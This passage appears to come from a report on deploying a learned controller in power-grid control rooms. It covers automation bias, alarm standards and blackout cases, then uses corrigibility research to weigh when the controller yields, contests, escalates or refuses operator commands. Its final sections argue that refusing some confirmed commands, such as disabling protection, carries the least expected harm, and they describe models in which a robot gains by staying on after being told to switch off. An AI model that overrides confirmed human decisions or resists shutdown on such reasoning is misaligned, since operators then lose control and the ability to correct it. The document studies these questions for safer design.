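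Wickens and colleagues raise five objections to the main experiment. The most important is that the valve failed while the procedure software kept working, never recommending a wrong step or hiding a critical fact from the crew. A working aid could well help people deal with a broken valve, so the experiment might not show what happens when the aid itself is wrong.

*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) continues Jamieson and Skraaning's side of the argument, using three aviation incidents to argue that researchers often define automation failure too narrowly. Automation can work as designed and still mislead people because a sensor has given it bad data. The same could happen on a grid if the model shows an open breaker as closed. This is a good reason to study more kinds of failure, but the procedure software in the nuclear experiment did not give this kind of misleading advice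 either.

The critics also question the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant measurements had been, and the researchers compared their answers with experts' ratings. But an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing that the valve is open. The researchers replied that stopping a realistic scenario to ask questions would disturb the crew, and that the 2014 meta-analysis had itself included many indirect measures. Both points are fair, but they don't show that the crews better understood the plant's current state.

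Eight crews may also be too few to reveal a real difference in performance. The researchers therefore added data from two more scenarios in the same series, and still found no effect. They calculated that the larger dataset had a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they were looking for. That makes a large effect less likely, though a small one could still matter in a control room.

The remaining objections are that the experiment did not measure routine performance and that operators reported more difficulty working with the system and staying involved in the task when there was more automation. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because performance had not changed, and suggested that the operators might have been unfamiliar with the software. But experienced operators may notice that they are losing track before it affects their results, so a company testing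 a controller should take such complaints seriously.

### Why experts might do better

Expertise probably explains part of the difference. Licensed operators know how a plant normally behaves, so they may notice a wrong reading that a student would accept. Unlike a student alone in a laboratory, they also work in crews, with colleagues and procedures that can catch a mistake.

However, trained professionals can still lose awareness of the situation when using automation. In a set of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents involving automation, 58% involved crews who had lost this awareness. This figure does not measure how often automation causes such a loss, because lists of accidents leave out the flights on which pilots noticed the problem and recovered.

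Small samples make the expert studies harder to interpret. Jamieson and Skraaning list an experiment with 20 air traffic controllers as showing no effect of automation. The controllers used a program that predicted conflicts between aircraft, and when it was unreliable, they tended to do worse with it than without it. The difference was not statistically significant, so the result is compatible with either no effect or a harmful one.

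Most experiments also make failures more frequent than they would be in a control room. People often miss the first failure and then get better at catching later ones. In the nuclear study, every scenario included a stuck valve, so the crews may have expected trouble after the first scenario. They still varied widely in whether and when they found the remedy, so the task was not trivial. A grid controller might work for a year before its first serious error, and a one-day experiment cannot reproduce the complacency that could build up in that time.

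The nuclear study is a good reason not to base a deference policy on the assumption that more automation always makes expert operators perform worse. It provides little evidence that they would reject a plausible but wrong recommendation from a learned controller.

### Evidence from grid operators

Researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government laboratory, have tested a program closer to a learned controller. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that recommends actions to deal with problems found by contingency analysis. The researchers measured how long the participant took, how many grid changes the participant made and how far equipment remained outside its limits. A chest harness recorded variations in the time between heartbeats, which tend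 to shrink when mental effort rises, and questionnaires covered trust and workload.

The pilot had only one participant, which is enough to reveal that a screen is confusing or that a recommendation arrives too late, but not enough to give a useful estimate of how often operators accept bad advice. The researchers also point out that a contingency can have several reasonable remedies, which makes it hard to score a decision as right or wrong. A larger test could avoid this problem by including some recommendations that are clearly wrong, such as opening a line when that would immediately overload another.

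Operators' attitudes are easier to study than their decisions. In *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools*, Svensson, Borell and Osvalder (2026) surveyed 15 Nordic grid operators. The operators considered automation essential because the power system had become more volatile and needed more active balancing. They also worried about reliability, stress and the skills they would need. Some of their hesitation came from past experience with outdated systems and too many tools.

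Operators' doubts about automation do not necessarily protect them from automation bias. Someone who expresses doubts about a program in a questionnaire may still follow its advice late on a busy night shift. Distrust can also be dangerous, because an operator who has learned to ignore a controller's objections will probably ignore the correct ones too.

PNNL has also studied how operators understand a developing problem. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes training exercises in which operators from four utilities worked in a simulated control room. A trainer periodically asked them what had changed, what state the grid was in and what they expected to happen next, then rated their answers from 1 to 5. The researchers found that situation awareness did not fully capture how the operators thought. The operators moved quickly from describing the grid to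 planning what to do, and considered what could upset the plan. One operator, for example, could restore supply without help but thought it would be quicker with a line from a neighbouring company.

Those exercises are useful for designing a test of AI advice, although they did not test it themselves. An operator might correctly describe every overloaded line and still have no plan other than the controller's. To find out whether the operator could overrule the controller, a trainer would also have to ask what the operator would do without it.

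### Keeping operators able to overrule the controller

Operators need regular practice at the work they may have to take back. A company could have them plan some routine switching by hand each week, with the controller checking their plan before they carry it out. It could also run simulator sessions in which the controller stops working or gives bad advice. If people tend to miss the first failure they encounter, that failure should happen in a simulator. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis gave participants this kind of training, so the losses it found might be smaller for operators with it.

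Switching off a good controller so that operators can practice could increase their workload and make decisions less consistent. Balfe et al. found in *Impact of Automation* that people doing a complex control task reported less workload as automation increased, during both normal and disrupted operation. Performance also varied least between people at the highest level of automation. It therefore makes sense to schedule manual practice when the grid has plenty of spare capacity. The same experiment suggested that an intermediate level of automation could bring much of the benefit.

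Practice is of limited use if operators get all their information about the grid from the controller. Suppose the controller has the wrong position for a breaker and so wrongly reports that a line is at 85% of its limit. If the operator's display takes its figure from the controller, it will also show 85% and seem to confirm the error. The operator needs the original measurements and a contingency calculation that does not depend on the controller's output. Even then, both calculations may start from the same faulty state estimate, so the operator should be able to phone the substation to check the breaker's position.

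Operators also need to know where the software is likely to go wrong. According to Fallon, PNNL's current work includes a critical thinking course, which in one example involved about 12 hours of training, and a separate programme on AI. In one exercise, trainees compare cases that a model classified correctly with cases it got wrong, and note how they differ. This could teach a grid operator more than an overall accuracy figure, because a controller that is right 98% of the time may be much less reliable in that day's weather.

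### What a confirmation click proves

Many designs keep a person in charge by asking for approval. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, describes the NRC's comparison of two ways of doing this in a simplified nuclear control room. Under management by consent, the automation waits for the person to approve, while under management by exception, it goes ahead unless the person objects in time. People responded faster under management by exception in some tasks, but it sometimes increased their workload, perhaps because they had to track how much time they had left to object.

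In a second experiment, 31 people with no experience of nuclear plants worked through two scenarios of 45 steps each. The automation assessed each step or suggested a setting, and the participant approved or rejected its output. That output was wrong on six steps in each scenario. Participants knew that the automation was highly reliable but not perfect.

Someone who approved everything would have been right on 39 of the 45 steps, or 87%, without catching any errors. Watkins and colleagues therefore defined separate measures for approving correct output and rejecting wrong output. A grid company should use separate measures too, because an overall accuracy score could make a careless operator look competent.

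An operator's approval is strong evidence that a recommendation is right only if the operator rejects most of the wrong ones. Suppose a controller makes 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong, and an operator approves 89 of the 90 good ones and 8 of the 10 bad ones. Of the 97 approved recommendations, about 8% are wrong, compared with 10% before approval. If the operator had approved only one of the bad ones, about 1% would be wrong. An approval looks the same in both cases, and a company can tell them apart only by testing how operators respond to bad advice.

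Confirming a command after the controller has objected has the same weakness. The operator may have a good reason to go ahead, or may have clicked out of habit. The controller could ask for a brief reason, such as that the job is short, an automatic scheme is ready to act, or the model has a known error. That would give the company more evidence than a click, and might make the operator think again, but operators could get used to picking the first reason on the list. In an emergency, when even a few extra seconds may be too long, the controller could accept the confirmation at once and ask for the reason afterwards.

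Records of what operators looked at before deciding could also help. In the training exercises that Fallon's team is developing, researchers compare the displays an operator opens after an event with an ideal sequence. They use two scores:

content accuracy = matching steps ÷ (matching steps + extra steps + missing steps)

order accuracy = longest run of shared steps in the right order ÷ number of shared steps

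The steps in that run don't have to be consecutive. Suppose the ideal sequence is the alarm list, the network diagram, the generation display and the voltage display. An operator opens the network diagram, the alarm list, the generation display and then the weather forecast. Three steps match, one is extra and one is missing, so content accuracy is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Two of the three shared steps are in the right order relative to each other, so order accuracy is 67%.

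A good decision can still get a low score. The operator may have looked at the weather because lightning was approaching, and an experienced person might already know the voltages. An operator can also open a display without understanding it. But if an operator confirms a command half a second after a detailed objection appears, without opening anything, the company should not treat that click as a considered judgement.

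## How should the controller warn people who already get too many alarms?

An operator who dismisses a detailed objection in half a second may be busy with other messages. During a storm, the screens may already list tripped breakers, low voltages and failed meters while a repair crew waits on the phone. Each objection or handover from a controller gives the operator one more message to deal with. Refineries and chemical plants have had too many alarms for decades, and their alarm standards are a good starting point for a controller's messages.

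### What counts as an alarm

The International Society of Automation (ISA) publishes the main American standard, *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), usually called ISA-18.2. The standard defines an alarm as a sound or visual signal that alerts the operator to a malfunction, a deviation or an abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". In *Alarm Management*, the consultancy exida points out that this definition excludes messages meant for engineers or managers and notices of normal conditions, such as a pump that has stopped as planned.

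By this definition, many of a controller's messages would not be alarms. If the controller has connected a reactor under rules approved in advance, a log entry is enough. If it has found a cheaper layout for tomorrow, the operator can read about it later. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), a British engineering association's guide better known as EEMUA 191, separates alarms from alerts, events and prompts for similar reasons.

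A controller that escalates a growing overload is clearly raising an alarm. An objection to an operator's command is harder to classify, because the grid may still be normal and only the command would change that. The operator has just entered the command and is probably still looking at it, so the objection can appear beside it without a sound. A sound is useful only if the operator has turned to something else and time is running out.

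### Justifying each alarm

ISA-18.2, EEMUA 191 and the international standard IEC 62682 describe much the same process. A company first writes down its principles for alarms and lists the alarms it might need. It then reviews each one, a step called rationalization. ISA's *Basic Alarm Design* (2024) explains that this step determines the alarm's trigger value, priority and class, the consequence of ignoring it, and the action the operator should take. If nobody can name an action, the signal should not be an alarm.

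The current edition of IEC 62682, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), also covers the allowable response time. A remedy takes time to work too, so engineers have to set the alarm to trigger well before damage occurs.

Engineers then try to prevent repeated and redundant alarms. A voltage that hovers around 420 kilovolts could set off the same alarm every few seconds, so they might let the alarm clear only once the voltage falls below 418. If a substation loses power, software can suppress the dozens of low-voltage alarms that follow. After that, the company tracks how often alarms occur and revises the ones that cause trouble.

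A learned controller is hard to fit into this process because it can warn about combinations of events that nobody has listed. Engineers could instead review each type of warning, such as a predicted overload, a voltage violation or a crew still at work on a line, and assign it a priority. They would also need a category for everything else, since an unfamiliar danger may be the most important to report.

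### How many alarms a person can handle

*Alarm Management By the Numbers*, by VanCamp of the automation vendor Emerson, reports that all three documents put the highest manageable average for one operator at 12 alarms an hour, and that about six an hour is very likely acceptable. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) gives more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes as an example of an alarm flood, which ends when the rate drops below five in 10 minutes. EEMUA 191 has treated fewer than 10 alarms in the first 10 minutes after a major upset as manageable and more than 100 as excessive.

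These figures come from editions that predate the IEC's 2022 and EEMUA's 2024 versions, and ISA began revising its standard in late 2022, so a company should check the latest texts before adopting a number. The standards were also written for process plants, where an alarm usually concerns one piece of equipment. A grid alarm may take longer to handle if the operator has to call another company.

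Many control rooms probably exceed the benchmarks. Lloyd's Register compared about 40 million alarm-related events on 11 ships with the IEC and EEMUA targets. It found too many alarms during upsets and an overwhelming number of nuisance alarms.

If operators already receive ten alarms an hour, a controller that adds four more takes them past the limit. The company would have to remove some existing alarms first or allow the controller fewer interruptions. An attention budget, a number for how often the controller may interrupt, could make this limit part of the controller's training.

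A low rate does not make the messages useful, though. Suppose an operator gives 200 commands in a 12-hour shift, and two of them are dangerous. The controller objects to both, but also to 5% of the 198 safe ones. That makes about 12 objections, or one an hour, which is well within the benchmark. Ten of the 12 are wrong, so the operator would soon learn to click through them. A company should track both the number of objections and the share that are justified.

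### Milford Haven, 1994

On the morning of July 24, 1994, an electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Staff kept one of them, a catalytic cracking unit, running. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), flammable liquid was being pumped into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed it as open. When the vessel filled, the liquid escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line, which was not designed for it. A pipe failed and released about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which exploded some five hours after the trouble began.

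In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. That is about 25 times the rate at which an alarm flood begins, and nobody can read, understand and act on messages that quickly. HSE concluded that having too many alarms made the operators' response less effective, and that their displays lacked the process overviews they needed.

The most useful message would have been that liquid was entering the vessel and none was leaving. An operator could have worked this out by comparing flows and levels on different screens, but the alarms left little time for it. The President's Commission found a similar problem at Three Mile Island, where more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones.

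A controller that sent a separate message for every predicted violation would make such a flood of alarms worse. One that compared the flows and reported the blocked outlet might have helped, if its message stood out from the other 275 alarms.

### Ohio, 2003

On August 14, 2003, operators at the Ohio grid company FirstEnergy had no alarms and did not know it. The blackout that day affected 50 million people in eight US states and Canada (Shepard, 2003, *DOE Report Says Blackout Was FirstEnergy's Fault*). *August 14th Blackout*, the official investigation by the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, describes what happened in the control room.

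| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:14 pm | The last valid alarm arrives, and the alarm software then stalls |
| 2:32 pm | A neighbouring company phones about a line that briefly tripped |
| 2:41 pm | The main server fails, and its programs move to a backup |
| 2:54 pm | The backup server fails |
| 3:05 pm | The first of three major lines hits a tree and disconnects |
| 3:08 pm | Technicians restart the main server, but the alarms stay frozen |
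| 3:32 pm | The second line disconnects |
| 3:41 pm | The third line disconnects |
| 3:42 pm | An operator tells the technicians that the alarms are not working |

The rest of the system still collected mostly valid measurements, so the operators could have scanned them by hand if they had known about the failure. They took the absence of alarms to mean the grid was fine, and used outdated information to dismiss warnings from other people. The operator who took the 2:32 call discounted it because FirstEnergy's own system showed nothing. Some paper charts kept scrolling with flat lines, and investigators found no sign that anyone noticed.

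The three lines were carrying 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings when they touched overgrown trees, so an overload alarm would not have predicted the faults. A working alarm system would still have reported the loss of the first line 26 minutes before the loss of the second. The grid was no longer N-1 secure after that first loss. It is uncertain whether the operators would have used the 26 minutes well, because FirstEnergy did not routinely run contingency analysis after such events. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) warns against naming the failed alarm software as a cause and places responsibility on decisions by people and organisations.

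### Knowing that the controller works

NERC's *Real-time Reliability Monitoring and Analysis Capabilities* requires transmission operators and balancing authorities to have a monitor that notifies operators when the alarm software fails. FERC approved this rule in its *Order Approving Reliability Standards* (2016), 13 years after the blackout. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) adds that the monitor must not fail together with the alarm software, and gives "heartbeat" monitors as an example. In a typical heartbeat design, one program sends a regular signal, and a separate program raises an alarm if the signal stops.

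A learned controller needs such a signal even more than alarm software does. If the controller normally flags a command only once or twice a shift, several hours without a warning don't indicate a fault. The operator needs to be able to tell a command that passed the check from one the controller never checked.

A test of the whole path from input to screen would be better than a simple heartbeat, which shows only that a program is running. After FirstEnergy's technicians restarted the server at 3:08 pm, its diagnostics confirmed that every expected process was running, yet the alarms were still frozen. Every few minutes, a separate program could give the controller a simulated command that would clearly overload a line, and check that the right objection reached the display software. The test message should stay hidden so that it does not become another nuisance. If no objection arrived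 within ten seconds, the operator would get an alarm.

The operator's display should also show when the controller last received data. This would help someone who already suspected a fault, but FirstEnergy's flat charts are a reason not to rely on people noticing when a number stops changing.

A backup controller should start from a clean state instead of copying the memory of the one that failed. FirstEnergy's alarm program moved to the backup server while still stalled, and that server failed 13 minutes later.

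### What an objection should contain

When the controller objects, it needs to identify the command, the violation it predicts, the time left, one alternative and what will happen if nobody answers. For example, three parallel lines carry 900 MW to a city, and at 1:30 pm the operator schedules one to go out of service at 2 pm.

| Part of the message | Example |
|---|---|
| Command | Open line B at 2 pm for maintenance |
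| Predicted violation | If line A or C then fails, the last line will carry 180% of its limit |
| Time left | 10 minutes to choose the alternative without delaying the crew |
| Alternative | First cut the transfer to 500 MW, which takes 20 minutes |
| Without an answer | Line B stays in service |

The message should use the names that operators use. In 2003 the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), FirstEnergy's reliability coordinator, received signals that breakers had opened. But its staff had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and sometimes also look up which monitored part of the grid was affected. They could not click on an alarm for details. They missed the alarms and learned only that evening that the first line had tripped.

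One alternative is enough for the first screen, because comparing several takes time. The operator can click to see the others and the data behind the prediction. Showing only one risks automation bias, so the screen should show the violation first and make the alternative as easy to reject as to accept.

The default in the last row depends on the command. Leaving a line in service is reasonable if the operator ordered it opened for routine maintenance, but it could be disastrous if the line is badly overloaded. Engineers should set the default for each type of command in advance.

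### When to merge messages

According to the Task Force, MISO's contingency analysis showed several hundred violations around 3 pm on the day of the 2003 blackout. Some concerned FirstEnergy, but an operator has little idea where to start with a list that long.

A controller should send one message for all the violations that a single action would fix. In the example above, losing line A and losing line C are separate contingencies, but cutting the transfer solves both. The message should give the worst loading and the earliest deadline, with the full list of violations underneath. Two overloads that need different remedies, or that different people must deal with, should get separate messages even if the same storm caused them.

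Once the operator has confirmed a command, the controller should not repeat its objection unless the danger has grown substantially, for example from a predicted loading of 110% to 140%. During an alarm flood, it can also hold back suggestions about cost or next-day plans. It should still give any warning with a short deadline, however many other messages there are.

### AI tools for alarms

AI might also help with the alarms that grid operators already receive. In June 2026, Choi presented a tool for this called the SCADA Enhanced Alarm Intelligence Tool, or SEA-IT. SCADA is the system that collects measurements from substations and sends commands to them. SEA-IT runs an AI model on a company's own computers, which suits grid companies because security rules discourage cloud use. Choi gives no results, so the tool is not yet evidence that AI reduces overload or helps operators find the important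 alarm.

The tool is part of a larger project, *eGridGPT* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024), which uses language models to interpret data and suggest actions, and simulations to check the suggestions. A human operator makes the final decision. In the project's early case study, a language model matched equipment in the control room's grid model with the same equipment in the planning model, where it often had a different name. When the researchers simulated a real event with the converted model, the power flows closely matched those from the control room's own model. The study didn't cover alarms, but the same ability could help translate a breaker alarm into the name of a line, which MISO's staff had to do by hand.

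Summaries could also recreate FirstEnergy's problem on a smaller scale. If a tool condenses 275 alarms into five messages and leaves out the one that matters, the operator has no reason to look further. A grid company could test for this by replaying alarm records from past storms and measuring how many critical alarms the tool omits, as well as how much it shortens the list. Operators should then work through the same events with and without the tool, to find out whether it helps them identify the problem sooner.

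## When should the controller yield, contest, escalate or refuse?

Even a short, clear objection delays the operator, and it may persuade the operator to withdraw a correct command. Carrying out a wrong command can do far more harm. A grid company can compare these harms with simple arithmetic. Contesting usually comes out as the better choice, but refusing does so only if the controller is good at telling right commands from wrong ones.

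### What each response costs

Suppose the controller flags an operator's command as dangerous. Let *p* be the chance that the command really is harmful, in the sense that an operator who knew all the facts would withdraw it. Obeying a harmful command causes a loss *H*, blocking a sound one causes a loss *B*, and contesting causes a delay that costs *D*. When challenged, the operator corrects a harmful command with probability *q* and wrongly withdraws a sound one with probability *e*. The average costs are then:

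yield = *pH*

refuse = (1 − *p*)*B*

contest = *D* + *p*(1 − *q*)*H* + (1 − *p*)*eB*

The last formula adds up the delay, the harmful commands that the operator confirms anyway and the sound ones that the operator drops.

Let *p* be 20%, *H* 100, *B* 20, *D* 3, *q* 80% and *e* 5%. The average loss is 20 from yielding, 16 from refusing and 3 + 4 + 0.8 = 7.8 from contesting. Contesting has the lowest loss because the operator catches most of the harmful commands and seldom gives up a sound one.

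Suppose an overload is growing while the operator reads the objection, so that the loss from delay, *D*, is 30. Contesting then has a loss of 34.8, and refusing looks best. With these figures, refusing has a lower loss than contesting when *D* exceeds 11.2.

Contesting also loses its advantage if the operator habitually clicks through objections. If *q* falls to 20% and the delay still adds a loss of 3, the expected loss from contesting is 19.8, about the same as from yielding.

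The same formula applies to escalating a command, with different values. A shift supervisor may take longer to answer but make fewer mistakes. With a delay loss of 6, *q* at 95% and *e* at 2%, the expected loss from escalating is 7.3, slightly less than from contesting with the operator alone.

### How far to trust the estimate of harm

Refusing does less expected damage than yielding when *p* is greater than *B* ÷ (*B* + *H*), which is one in six here, or about 17%. An estimate of 20% is only just above that. If *p* is actually 5%, the expected damage is 5 from yielding and 19 from refusing, almost four times as much.

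An error of that size could easily happen. The controller that flagged both dangerous commands in a shift of 200 also flagged 5% of the safe ones, so about 17% of its flagged commands were dangerous, almost exactly the break-even point. If a storm raised its false-alarm rate to 20%, it would flag about 40 safe commands along with the two dangerous ones, and the dangerous share would drop to about 5%. The controller might still report 17%, because it had learned that figure in ordinary weather.

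*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) warns that standard reinforcement learning gives no hard guarantee against catastrophic actions, especially in rare disturbances or conditions unlike those in training. An estimate of *p* learned from the same data would probably have the same weakness. Delay also does the most harm in rare disturbances, so the controller's estimate is often least reliable when contesting seems too slow and refusal therefore seems attractive.

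People have to choose the values of *H* and *B*, and they can get those wrong too. If blocking a sound command could cause a blackout as bad as the one the controller fears, *B* equals *H*, and refusing is better than yielding only when *p* is above one half.

### What a confirmation adds

The controller can refuse only after the operator has confirmed the command, and that confirmation is evidence that the command is sound. Suppose 20 of 100 flagged commands are harmful, and the operator declines to confirm 80% of harmful commands (*q*) and 5% of sound ones (*e*). The operator then confirms 4 harmful commands and 76 sound ones. Only 4 of the 80 confirmed commands are harmful, so *p* has fallen from 20% to 5%, and the controller's own figures imply that it should now obey.

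The controller would have needed an initial estimate of about 49% to justify refusing a confirmed command. But if the operator barely looks at objections and catches only 20% of harmful commands, 16 of the 92 confirmed commands are harmful, or 17%, and refusing again has a very slightly lower expected loss than obeying.

### Why a machine might accept being stopped

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines a closely related question, whether a machine has any reason to let a person switch it off. It models a robot that tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure how much a particular action is worth to them. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Switching off is worth zero.

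A rational person allows the action only if it is worth more than zero, so a robot that waits for approval is protected from its own mistakes and loses nothing when it is right. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) explains this with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, Alice approves 60% of the time, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

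If the range is −10 to 90, the assistant is already fairly sure that Alice wants the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so asking is still slightly better. An assistant that was completely certain would gain nothing by asking.

People also make mistakes, which reduces the value of waiting. When the robot's belief about the value of the action follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that:

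gain from waiting = σ² × *r* − |μ| × *c*

Here μ is the robot's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance, which measures the robot's uncertainty. The term *r* measures how strongly the person's chance of approving rises with the action's true value, and *c* is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. A robot should wait when it is very uncertain and its supervisor is competent, but not when it is nearly certain and its supervisor is unreliable. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch.

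Designers cannot solve this by making the controller uncertain about everything. In the model, excess uncertainty makes the robot less useful. This loss grows with the number of available actions, and a large grid has thousands of switching actions.

The result also depends on the machine's aim. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the robot in the game is already trying to serve the person's interests, and that getting a machine to do this is a hard, unsolved problem. Most grid controllers instead learn to maximise a fixed score, such as one for avoiding overloads. They have no uncertainty about that score, so the off-switch game gives no reason to expect them to defer, and their designers have to build deference in separately.

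### When obedience does harm

In a control room, the controller often has to judge a person's command, the reverse of the off-switch game, where the person judges the machine's proposal. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a robot that has to judge orders in this way. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot infers the person's aims from past orders, then either obeys or does what seems better for those aims.

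A robot with a correct model does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and better if the person makes mistakes. It can gain this advantage only by sometimes disobeying. The advantage is eventually larger when the person makes more mistakes, but it takes longer to appear because mistaken orders are poor evidence of what the person wants.

The result can reverse when the model is wrong. In simulations with ten possible actions, Milli and colleagues varied the features that the robot used to describe each action. A robot that lacked features that mattered to the person disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient than necessary, but it still did better than one that always obeyed.

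A grid controller's model will nearly always leave out some relevant information. It may have no field for a crew's working hours or for a phone call about a damaged joint. If an operator keeps taking lines out of service for such reasons, the controller can model those orders only as mistakes. It would then give less weight to the operator's judgement just when the operator has information the controller lacks.

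Milli and colleagues propose a way to detect features missing from a robot's model. The robot obeys a first batch of orders (ten in their simulation) and checks how often its model would have led it to the same action after seeing each order alone. If the match is poor, the model probably lacks something, and the robot continues to obey. This improved results when features were missing. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how the check can fail. If the robot's software treats two different actions as the same one, the robot will seem to predict every order correctly and then carry out the wrong action. A controller that confused two breakers with similar names could make this mistake.

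Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better. That advice suits a control room, though it comes from a simple simulation in which each decision had no effect on the next.

### Assumptions that fail in a control room

Both models describe human error as random noise that matters less as the stakes rise. In one common version, the chance of approving an action worth *U* is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where β measures how error-prone the person is. If β is 10, the person approves an action that loses 5 about 38% of the time, but one that loses 50 less than 1% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses a similar model, in which people choose almost at random between options of nearly equal value. It lists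 time pressure as one cause of random choices.

Operators under stress can also make large errors in the same direction. At Three Mile Island, a misleading water level led trained operators to cut back emergency cooling for long periods. A controller using the noise model would trust a confirmation from such operators too much, because it would assume they were very unlikely to be wrong about something so important. Assuming that stressed operators are usually wrong would be no better, since ERCOT's operators were under great stress when they correctly cut demand in Texas.

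The decision model also assumes that the operator can catch harmful commands that the controller flags, but the operator may be unable to if both rely on the same faulty state estimate. With *q* at zero and *e* at 5%, the operator's confirmation leaves *p* at about 21%, so it adds no reassurance. Agreement between the operator and the controller is equally weak evidence in that case.

In other cases, the person and the machine each know something the other does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) shows that the machine may then do better by not always waiting for the person's decision, even if the person is perfectly rational. In the paper's example, a person wants to delete some files and knows which version of the operating system is running, while the machine knows only which version the deletion code was written for.

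| Operating system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The four combinations of version (1.0 or 2.0) and code (old or new) are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of zero. If the machine always waits, the person cannot tell which code is about to run, so their best plan is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the machine runs old code at once and waits only with new code, the average rises to 1.75, because old code does little damage when it is the wrong code for the version, and the person knows that a request for approval means new code.

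The case for letting the controller act alone depends on it being unable to tell the operator what it knows. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make every decision. A controller that includes its prediction and data in an objection comes closer to this condition than one that only asks for approval, but it cannot fully meet it because nobody can read thousands of measurements in a few seconds. They also find that a limited channel can make the machine defer less than it would with no channel, so adding a message box does not guarantee more deference.

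A controller can also misunderstand a reply. In the second hotel example, asking was worth 40.5 and booking at once was worth 40. A 2% chance of mishearing Alice's answer would lower the value of asking to about 39.7, less than booking at once. Operators repeat spoken orders back to catch such mistakes, and a controller should likewise display how it has interpreted a reply.

A controller that guesses the operator's purpose from a few actions can become impossible to correct. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives the example of a robot helping a person build one of two shapes from blocks. If the robot starts more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, no move by the person can stop it from building that shape, because each move is also consistent with the robot's guess. The paper's remedy is for the robot to treat the person's moves as deliberate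 signals. In a control room, it would be simpler to let the operator state the purpose, for example that a line is coming out of service for a repair and not to relieve congestion.

The off-switch game also ends after one decision and attaches no penalty to asking. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines what happens without those assumptions. In its 100-round game, the person rejects the robot's first proposal and tells it to switch off, but the robot gains more by staying on because it has other actions to suggest. The proposed remedy is a third reply, "wait", which rejects the current action without switching the robot off. In a control room, rejecting one switching plan should likewise leave the controller free to offer another, while a stop command should end all its activity. When asking carries a penalty, the robot asks less often and sometimes takes an uncertain action without checking.

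### A rule for commands

These results suggest a simple deference policy, which the controller would apply in this order:

1. If the operator tells the controller to stop, it stops.
2. If a separate protection system blocks the command, the controller reports which rule blocked it and who can bypass that rule.
3. If the command would disable a safeguard or affect another company's grid, the controller escalates it to whoever has the authority to approve it.
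4. If the controller predicts harm and an answer can arrive in time, it contests the command and then follows the operator's decision.
5. Otherwise it yields, and sends any warning at the same time.

The table applies this policy to three commands, with *p* at 20%, *q* at 80% and *e* at 5%. The losses are invented, but their relative sizes are realistic enough to show how the best response changes.

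| Command | *H* | *B* | *D* | Yield | Refuse | Contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a line, leaving the grid insecure | 100 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 16 | 5.8 |
| Cut off customers to prevent a collapse | 20 | 1,000 | 50 | 4 | 800 | 90.8 |
| Disable a protection scheme | 1,000 | 20 | 3 | 200 | 16 | 43.8 |

If an operator asks to open a line for maintenance and the N-1 check fails, the controller should warn the operator, then open the line if the operator confirms. Operators usually schedule maintenance well ahead, so the warning causes almost no disruption, and they may have good reasons to accept the failed check.

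Cutting off customers needlessly does limited damage, but blocking a necessary cut could bring down the whole grid. Contesting the order also carries a high expected harm, partly because it might make the operator hesitate. Even a 5% chance that the operator wrongly withdraws the order adds 40 to the expected harm. The controller would need to be more than 98% sure that the order was harmful before refusing had a lower expected harm than obeying.

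The controller should still warn the operator if it expects the load cut to make things worse, as automatic load shedding did in Spain by raising the voltage. It can give the warning while carrying out the order. If the order covers 40 feeders and one of them supplies a hospital whose backup generator is out of service, the controller could disconnect the other 39 at once and ask the operator about the hospital's feeder. The company would have to agree to this exception in advance, because a controller that changes orders on its own initiative is partly refusing them.

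**Disabling protection.** Technicians often need a protection scheme out of service for testing, and a short wait rarely matters. But if the command is a mistake, the next fault could destroy equipment or kill someone. Of the three responses in the table, refusing carries by far the least expected harm.

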